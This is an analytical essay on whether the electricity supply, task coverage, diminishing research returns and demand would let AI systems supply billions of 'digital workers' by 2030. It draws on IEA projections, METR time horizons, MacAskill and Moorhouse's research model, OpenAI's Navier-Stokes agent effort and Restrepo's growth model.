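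They are also right that brains do general intellectual work on very little energy. The size of this advantage depends on the comparison. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* points out that a brain uses less than a millionth as much power as the largest supercomputer. But such a machine can do the computing of many brains. El Capitan, the world's top-ranked supercomputer in 2025, performs 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on 29.7 megawatts, according to Gurses. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, El Capitan equals about 1,800 brains and uses roughly 800 times as much power as those brains would. AI chips use less power for the same number of operations because they work with less precise numbers.

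The objection is strongest for work that AI can't yet do, because nobody can measure how much computing such work takes until a machine has done it. If it took 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s per worker, energy would be a serious obstacle even to matching small groups of people. Matching ten million researchers would take 2.4 million systems running around the clock. At 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, they would draw 240 gigawatts, as much as digital workers would need to match the hours of the entire human workforce.

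## How fast the electricity supply for AI can grow

Matching the human workforce would take about 340 gigawatts at the median estimate, or 770 if AI companies also keep developing new models. The world generates far more electricity than either amount, but getting it to a new data centre can take much longer than building the centre.

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. In April 2026, it projected that the total would reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030 and that AI-focused use would triple. In November, its *World Energy Outlook* put the 2030 total at about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson (2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Evans (2026) writes on the news site Carbon Brief that the Outlook's main scenarios otherwise changed little from the year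 before, despite the energy shock that followed the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

### How the IEA makes its projection

The IEA's projection in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) starts from the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship over the next five years. AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones, so shipments of AI chips largely determine the result. In the central projection, the Base Case, yearly shipments of these chips grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, manufacturers add around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year, and AI-focused data centres use about 465 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 53 gigawatts.

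This method bases the projection on the equipment that factories expect to make, rather than on the data centres that companies say they will build. The result is cautious, because AI-focused electricity use would grow by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would pass 465 terawatt-hours in 2028.

The IEA expects a slowdown because data centres have to wait years for grid connections and electrical equipment, memory chips are scarce, investors have become more cautious and some communities are resisting new sites. It has therefore moved its high-growth projection, the Lift-Off Case, closer to the Base Case for the next few years. It thinks growth after 2030 could be faster than projected, because factories and grids will have had time to expand and people may use AI for more energy-intensive work.

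The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 analysis, gives possible totals for 2035 of more than 1,700 terawatt-hours in the Lift-Off Case, about 970 if efficiency improves faster than expected, and about 700 if people adopt AI more slowly.

### Why other forecasts are higher

AI companies are planning for much faster growth. According to the IEA, the leading companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts of new capacity. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had commitments for about 30 gigawatts, roughly 16 times the 1.9 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of that year.

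Such plans are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Texas, requests to connect large electricity users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. A developer can apply in several places and build wherever it gets a connection first, so one data centre may appear in several queues. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of proposed projects to go ahead, and many grid operators now ask applicants for more money upfront to discourage speculative requests.

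Announcements also usually give the most power a site could draw, while a projection in terawatt-hours reflects average use. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, found that among the data centres it examined, those of big cloud companies used 75% of their grid capacity on average and smaller shared ones used 57%. At those rates, average use of 53 gigawatts would require roughly 70 to 90 gigawatts of grid capacity.

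This difference explains why one of Epoch AI's forecasts looks higher than the IEA's. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that AI data centres in the United States could need more than 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. If the country kept its 72% share of AI computing power, AI data centres worldwide would need about 70 gigawatts, which is close to what the Base Case requires.

Newer evidence suggests that both forecasts are too low. The sites Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the 96 sites now on its list, with their 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, hold about the same share, the world has about 34 gigawatts of AI equipment. Adding 40% for facility overhead and assuming average use of 75% gives an average electricity use of 36 gigawatts, already two-thirds of the IEA's figure for 2030. AI's electricity use would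 have to grow by only about 11% a year to reach that figure.

Chip sales also suggest faster growth than the Base Case. In the Base Case, the number of AI chips shipped grows by about 17% a year, but the computing power sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Both rates could hold only if chips became more than twice as powerful every year. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because the IEA counts a data centre as AI-focused only if it has large numbers of AI chips.

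Epoch AI also finds that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The world total may be growing more slowly, since companies could be concentrating their chips in fewer places. But the record means that the most determined builders have so far found the power they need.

### Grid connections, transformers and turbines

Developers can finish a data centre long before they can get everything needed to power it. The IEA gives these lead times:

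| What the developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1 to 3 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they tend to cluster, and in some states and cities they account for 20% to 30% of demand. A large new site there may need new power lines and substations, and the grid operator has to study each request to make sure the grid can handle it. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked for 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily limited them to 1.2 gigawatts.

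The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity that companies plan to build by 2030. If AI-focused sites lost a fifth of their projected growth, they would draw an average of about 46 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 53. At 25% growth a year, they would reach 53 gigawatts about eight months later than projected. Some grid operators connect a data centre sooner if it agrees to use less electricity when supplies are tight.

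Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are scarce partly because manufacturers lack specialised steel and skilled workers. Gas turbines are even harder to get. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, but American customers alone ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025. Customers elsewhere placed nearly 60% of the world's orders, so manufacturers received more than two years' worth of orders in one year. Data centres caused only part of this demand. About 10% of the American orders were clearly for powering data centres directly, although utilities in areas with many data centres ordered another 24 gigawatts.

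### Generating power on site

A data centre with its own power station can start operating without waiting for a grid connection. Developers plan more than 100 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity at data centres, mostly in the United States, but only about 5.6 gigawatts were under construction when the IEA wrote its April report. Satellite images from February 2026 showed that work had not begun on 75% of the capacity the IEA could track.

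On-site power stations need spare turbines because data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, since it needs maintenance and sometimes breaks down. If a one-gigawatt data centre had ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently, all ten would be available only 60% of the time. The IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. Even then, a fault in a shared gas pipeline could stop them all.

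AI chips also change their power use faster than turbines can adjust. In one recorded case, power use in part of a data centre training AI rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical fast-starting gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill, so the site needs batteries or other storage to cover the difference.

All this makes on-site power expensive. The IEA puts the cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour with turbines available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, enough to serve 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand after allowing for spare turbines.

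### Permits and local opposition

Power stations, pipelines and data centres all need permits, and local residents can oppose them. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites from Data Center Watch. People object to the environmental effects and fear higher electricity bills.

Local opposition could also make data centres more expensive by weakening political support for tax breaks, which at least 37 American states offered in late 2025. But governments still generally want data centres. The European Commission aims to triple the European Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the American government has tried to speed up permits. Local opposition will slow the growth of global capacity less if developers can move their projects to places where they are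 welcome.

### Whether money can remove the limits

AI companies can pay far more for power than most other customers. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, mainly because of its chips. At the turbine prices the IEA uses, the gas turbines needed to supply that kilowatt reliably cost about $1,900 to $4,300, or 4% to 11% as much. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, says energy will probably account for only 20% of capital spending related to data centres through 2030.

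Electricity is also a small part of the price of AI labour. At the median estimate, paying $220 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 would add less than 5 cents to the price of an hour of work. Leaving the chips idle is much more expensive. If a one-gigawatt data centre and its equipment lose their value over five years, waiting one year for power wastes $8 billion to $10 billion.

A company with this much to lose can outbid other buyers for turbines, pay for batteries or build beside an existing power station. The Colossus data centre in Memphis began with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines, then used fewer once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection. Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the expected growth in world electricity demand to 2030, so there are many other buyers for AI companies to outbid.

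The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. Paying more moves a company up the queue for turbines, but the total supply grows only when manufacturers build more factories. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that they are cautious about expanding. Companies also can't normally get permits or places in a grid queue by bidding more. Money will probably get a few leading developers the power they want over the next few years, while others wait longer.

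### Solar power, nuclear plants and data centres in orbit

Solar panels avoid the shortage of turbines. In a sunny place, panels produce about 20% of their rated power averaged over the year, so each kilowatt of steady demand needs about 5 kilowatts of panels, plus 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the night. If installed panels cost $1 per watt and batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, the total is about $8,600, roughly a fifth of the data centre's price per kilowatt. Long cloudy periods would require backup or less computing. A one-gigawatt site would need about 100 square kilometres for its panels.

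The world's solar panels already generate six times as much electricity as the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030. But the agency expects data centres to get almost as much electricity from gas that year as from renewables, about 340 terawatt-hours compared with 360. Kitson reports that the Outlook projects gas will provide around 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal nearly half of that for AI data centres in China.

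Nuclear power will take longer. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, conditional agreements between data centre operators and developers of small modular reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. Manufacturers hope to build these reactors largely in factories. The IEA expects the first commercial ones around 2030, so they can contribute little before then. Microsoft has a deal for 835 megawatts from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner aims to restart in 2027. Amazon has an agreement for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant, whose reactors were already running. The IEA projects that nuclear generation for data centres will rise from about 75 terawatt-hours to nearly 120 in 2030.

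Satellites can get almost constant sunlight and don't need a grid connection. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027.

A test with one 700-watt chip in orbit is little evidence of what running millions there would cost. One gigawatt would require about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, and more than a square kilometre of radiators, because there is no air to carry away heat. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually. A million tonnes is hundreds of times the mass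 that all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to change the total much by 2030.

### How many AI workers the supply could run

OpenAI's chips used about 220 watts per digital worker in 2025, including those used to develop new models. At that rate, the 53 gigawatts the IEA projects for 2030 could run about 240 million digital workers. That is 24 times the number of human researchers, but equal to about a quarter of the world's knowledge workers and only 7% of its workforce.

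| Efficiency gain by 2030 | Power per worker | Digital workers | Human total they could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 watts | 240 million | All researchers |
| Chips improve 30–40% a year | 41–59 watts | 0.9–1.3 billion | About all knowledge workers |
| Tenfold | 22 watts | 2.4 billion | Nearly the working hours of the whole workforce |
| Hundredfold | 2.2 watts | 24 billion | The waking hours of everyone alive |

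The second row uses the IEA's estimate of how fast leading AI chips have improved over the past decade. This is an optimistic assumption about the hardware, because data centres will still be using some older chips in 2030. The third row accounts for weekend work.

At the recent pace, software improvements could make AI a hundred times more efficient within two years at work that GPT-5 could already do, but AI workers that are kept up to date with the best models may stay close to the first row. If efficiency doesn't improve and AI's electricity use keeps growing 25% a year after 2030, AI wouldn't match the workforce one for one until about 2042.

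The IEA's projection could easily be too low by a factor of two, which would double every worker count in the table. The uncertainty about power per worker is much larger. With Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity, the same 53 gigawatts could run from 14 million to 10 billion digital workers before any gain in efficiency. Even at the low end, digital workers would outnumber human researchers, but only if AI companies used nearly all of the electricity for this kind of work rather than for recommender systems and other services.

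## Whether more AI workers means more useful intellectual work

AI's electricity supply could run 240 million digital workers in 2030, but that figure covers only tasks AI can do, because nobody can measure how many tokens a model needs for work it can't finish. If AI could only translate, enough chips would still equal billions of digital workers, and the world would have far more translation than it could use.

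Most jobs mix tasks AI can do with tasks it can't. In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, the professor Ethan Mollick lists teaching, research, annual reports and support for students among his own duties. An AI system that takes over one or two of these changes his job but doesn't replace him. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in a job, and does them instantly and for free. The person still has to do the rest, so output per person can rise by a factor of at most

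$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If AI does half the hours of work, output can at most double. The limit is tenfold if AI does 90% of the hours and a hundredfold if it does 99%. Going from a million AI workers to a billion doesn't raise this limit. It rises if AI can do a wider range of tasks, or if employers reorganise jobs so that more of the work suits AI.

### How long and how varied AI's tasks are

METR's "time horizon" is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In early 2025 it was doubling about every seven months, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but that forecast was soon out of date, according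 to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long.

A working month is about 170 hours, which is nearly four doublings from 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, models will reach month-long software tasks between about mid-2027 and mid-2028. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated that this would happen between 2028 and 2031.

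The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Doubling the horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

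Most employers also need more than an even chance of success. If a project has ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody corrects the failures, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. On much longer jobs, models do part of the work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes for weeks. Some programs are tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%.

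Software is also unusually easy to check. Developers improve models partly by rewarding successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

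Epoch AI tried AI on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The paper says benchmarks make AI look more capable than this, partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models for the test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including two newer ones, met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is one small organisation, so its results may not apply to other kinds of office. Still, someone has to finish work that meets two-thirds of the requirements, and that person may not save much time.

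Even short tasks can be hard to hand over. Epoch AI went through emails that one of its researchers had received and asked why AI hadn't handled them. To deal with an email about a possible job, an AI system would need information about whether the person wants the job and when they are free. Adding a hundred copies of the model wouldn't supply that information. Employees pick up such knowledge over months, but when Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, it found little evidence that they learned from experience.

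AI's effect on businesses has been small so far. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over three years, or about 0.6% in all, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. By comparison, the 100 million digital workers estimated for early 2026 equal about 4% of the world's workforce in hours, though that is capacity rather than work done.

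### Why more researchers bring smaller gains

Even where AI can do a whole job, doubling the number of workers may not double the result. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team, in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves that four strong players suggested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the game to show that greater ability can be worth more than a very large number of extra people.

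The paper's model of research includes two kinds of diminishing returns. First, ideas get harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, but technology advanced at roughly the same rate. Second, researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The paper takes *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 from earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With *λ* at 0.75, a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. A positive *β* means that progress slows as technology advances unless effort keeps growing. In the long run, technology grows at *λ/β* times the growth rate of effort, so if the number of researchers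 grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year.

Making a century of progress in a decade means progressing ten times as fast for ten years. To speed up research tenfold at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. Effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620, which the paper gives as 600. If the increase is gradual, effort has to double roughly every year.

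A 600-fold increase from ten million researchers would be equivalent to 6 billion researchers. At 96 watts each, that many digital workers would draw about 580 gigawatts. This is 16% of the world's electricity and more than ten times what the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030. Better models could provide part of the increase, since the paper counts ability as well as numbers. In its conservative case, effort grows fivefold each year after parity, which would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

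This conclusion depends heavily on how research speed grows with effort. With *λ* = 0.75, ten million times as much effort would speed up research almost 180,000-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But AI workers might first do the work that divides easily, leaving work that has to be done in sequence. In a footnote that credits the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of effort. The same increase in effort then speeds up research only about 13-fold, again before allowing for harder ideas. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear in this version. The historical record can't settle which version is right, because a twentyfold rise in effort over 90 years is little guide to a ten-million-fold rise over ten.

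The returns could also be better than the paper assumes. It cites work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication is a fall in average ability, because the most talented people become researchers first. Copies of a model don't get worse as their number grows. With *λ* = 1, the initial jump would be tenfold instead of 21.5-fold.

Early evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses its own models for research. METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research there in October 2026. According to Newsroom America, the heavily redacted study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. In the paper's model, doubling the pace takes 2.5 times the effort, so AI would be contributing 1.5 times as much as the human researchers. Counting workers could suggest a much larger contribution. If 1% of the chips Anthropic used at the end of 2025 had run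 agents for its researchers, at 15 digital workers per chip, they would have added about 180,000 workers, many times the company's staff. One likely reason for the difference is that AI research needs experiments, which take time and chips of their own.

### Experiments, equipment and physical work

The same limit applies to most of science. Chemists need laboratories and people to work in them, and a drug trial has to last long enough for patients to respond. If the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the supply of equipment and physical labour, each additional researcher will contribute less.

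MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical labour and equipment, *P*:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If *P* doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking rises from 21.5-fold to 80-fold, and thinking must then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. Over a decade that comes to about 7,400 times as much thinking, compared with 620 times in the simpler model. The paper allows for 10,000 times as much, and its conservative case still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

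The formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If every discovery needed a fixed amount of laboratory time, extra thinking would stop helping once AI had planned the best use of every laboratory. We can't tell from the 70% share which assumption is right, because it describes how research budgets are split today, when thinking is expensive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow fields don't hold back the rest. They expect the fastest progress in subjects that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. They also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment. If laboratory time is scarce, it could be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research on choosing the best experiments and analysing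 the data. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and companies could build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Better planning helps in any field where researchers now run badly chosen experiments, though it can't make patients respond faster. But a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't bring a century of progress in medicine. Average progress across fields can therefore look impressive while many of the things people most want from research arrive slowly.

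### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is a good test of what large numbers of AI workers can do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest effort of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. Under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

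OpenAI had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also set them easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used its Codex tool to gather the most useful ideas from each group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours.

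Solving the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion written tokens. If a day of human thought is 240,000 tokens, that is more than 2,000 years of work for one person. Epoch AI's median estimate implies 2.7 million tokens per working day, which would make it about 190 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits current prices. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $40 per million written tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and 130 billion tokens at that price would cost $5.2 million.

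The result shows that thousands of copies of a model can work together on one hard problem and finish it. It's unclear how much the number of copies helped, because OpenAI gives no comparison with a smaller team on the same problem, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort. The Euler solution, which persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, took fewer than 100 agents.

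People also made some of the important choices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and decided where to concentrate the effort. They began after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it became public. Either way, OpenAI had an unusual reason to think a famous problem was within reach.

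### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are likely to share blind spots. This matters most when people combine the copies' judgements, for example by averaging their forecasts. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, *n* copies are worth only as many independent judges as

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

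If the errors of 10,000 AI copies have a correlation of 0.1, the copies are worth about 10 independent judges, or about 100 if the correlation is 0.01. These correlations are invented, but even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes removes most of the benefit of a large team.

A proof checker changes this, because it rejects wrong answers and one right answer is enough. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. More copies still won't help if they share a blind spot that keeps them all from thinking of the right approach. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches, which should reduce this problem and duplicated effort.

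Few other kinds of work suit large numbers of AI workers as well as mathematics, where problems are stated exactly and a failed attempt uses only computing power. If 10,000 agents each wrote a research plan, someone would have to judge the plans. At half an hour each, that would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. METR's researchers had to judge the AI-designed tests this way and found nothing they could use.

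Success in mathematics, at least, doesn't require specialised software. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But difficult results aren't always useful. Plus Magazine points out that the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't affect how engineers and weather forecasters use the equations.

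### What happens if AI can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic on economics, works out what would happen to the economy if AI could do every kind of work. Restrepo calls some work a "bottleneck", which means that the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too, or its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary", which means that the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, the arts and academic economics as examples.

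In the model, people and computers can both do each type of work:

$$\text{work done} = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power used and *α* is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. (This *α* is unrelated to the constant in the research model.) If AI can't do the work at all, *α* is infinite. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every type of work and that the world's computing power grows without limit.

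It then pays to automate all bottleneck work. As long as one essential task depends on a fixed number of people, extra output elsewhere is worth less and less, so the economy gains most by using computing power for that task. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, human labour and computing power simply add together. In the case where all work is essential, total output is

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

where *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human labour and *A* converts computing power into output. As *Q* becomes much larger than *H*, output grows at the same rate as computing power.

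If AI also does science, technology improves as well, and growth is faster:

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Restrepo's model has no duplication of effort, and for that case Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.1. With that value, if computing power grew by 10% a year, output would grow by about 13%. Restrepo concludes that growth wouldn't explode unless computing power did. But this conclusion follows partly from the assumption that *α* settles at a fixed level. The feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible would lower *α* by making software more efficient.

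In the model, once AI can do all essential work, output grows in proportion to computing power, so the number of AI workers is a reasonable measure of output. Until then, the tasks that still need people can limit how much extra AI workers add. METR's and Epoch AI's tests suggest that many such tasks remain.

Restrepo also distinguishes between a transition limited by computing power and one limited by algorithms. In the first, AI takes over tasks gradually as chips become plentiful. In the second, chips are already plentiful, and AI takes over each task as soon as a model can do it. The token-based counts suggest that much office work is closer to the second case. If so, the useful supply of AI labour will rise in jumps as models gain new abilities, which a smooth projection from the number of chips would not show.

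### Whether anyone would use billions of AI workers

Employers also have to want the extra work. The limited evidence so far suggests that buyers are selective. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks. Mowshowitz considers the model no better than a less powerful Claude model for most purposes, though worth using for long or difficult tasks.

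Employers' spending gives a rough idea of current demand. The American firms in the survey that Orrell summarises expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's worth of work by GPT-5 costs $1 to $10, so this would buy 200 to 2,000 hours a year for each employee, or between a tenth of a full-time digital assistant and a whole one. The true amount is probably lower, since AI spending also covers things like training and software. Even so, American firms seem willing to pay for more than a tiny amount of AI labour relative to the size of their workforces.

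Lower prices would increase demand for intellectual work, but not necessarily enough to use all that AI could supply. Farming became far more productive during the twentieth century, but people didn't want much more food as it got cheaper, so agriculture shrank to less than 1% of American output. Demand for some intellectual work may be limited in the same way. A company needs only one set of accounts, and a reader has time for only so many reports. People also have to check or act on much of what AI produces, and the number of people grows slowly.

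Demand for research is harder to exhaust, because people have many unsolved problems. A small share of AI labour would also be enough to change research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only that a significant fraction of AI will do research, not most of it. If 1% of 3.5 billion AI workers did research, they would outnumber human researchers by more than three to one.

### What a headcount leaves out

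Counts of AI workers can also be too low, because they treat a fast worker as equivalent to several slow ones. The 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes worked for at most 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year, but they finished in four days. When each step depends on the one before, hiring more people can't produce a result that quickly. Anthropic already offers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for double the price, and a running session would count as one worker at either speed.

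Each copy of a model also has knowledge that no single person has. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AIs that do research to be experts in many fields, and so better at applying ideas from one field to another. Developers could train them for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. For now, copies share new discoveries less well than this suggests. Agents in a group can use each other's results by sending messages, but if models learn little from experience, they start each new project knowing little more than they did at the start of the last one.

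Ability is the hardest advantage to count. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, so copies of a model as good as the best of them would contribute far more than the same number of typical researchers. Specialised systems can also have abilities that no person has. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. Those hours equal about 15 years of work by all the world's researchers, but counts based on a language model's tokens leave AlphaFold out.

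The 300 billion hours overstate AlphaFold's value, however. Its predictions leave out details that experiments reveal and drug designers need. And no one would have paid for that much laboratory work, so most of the protein structures would have remained unknown.
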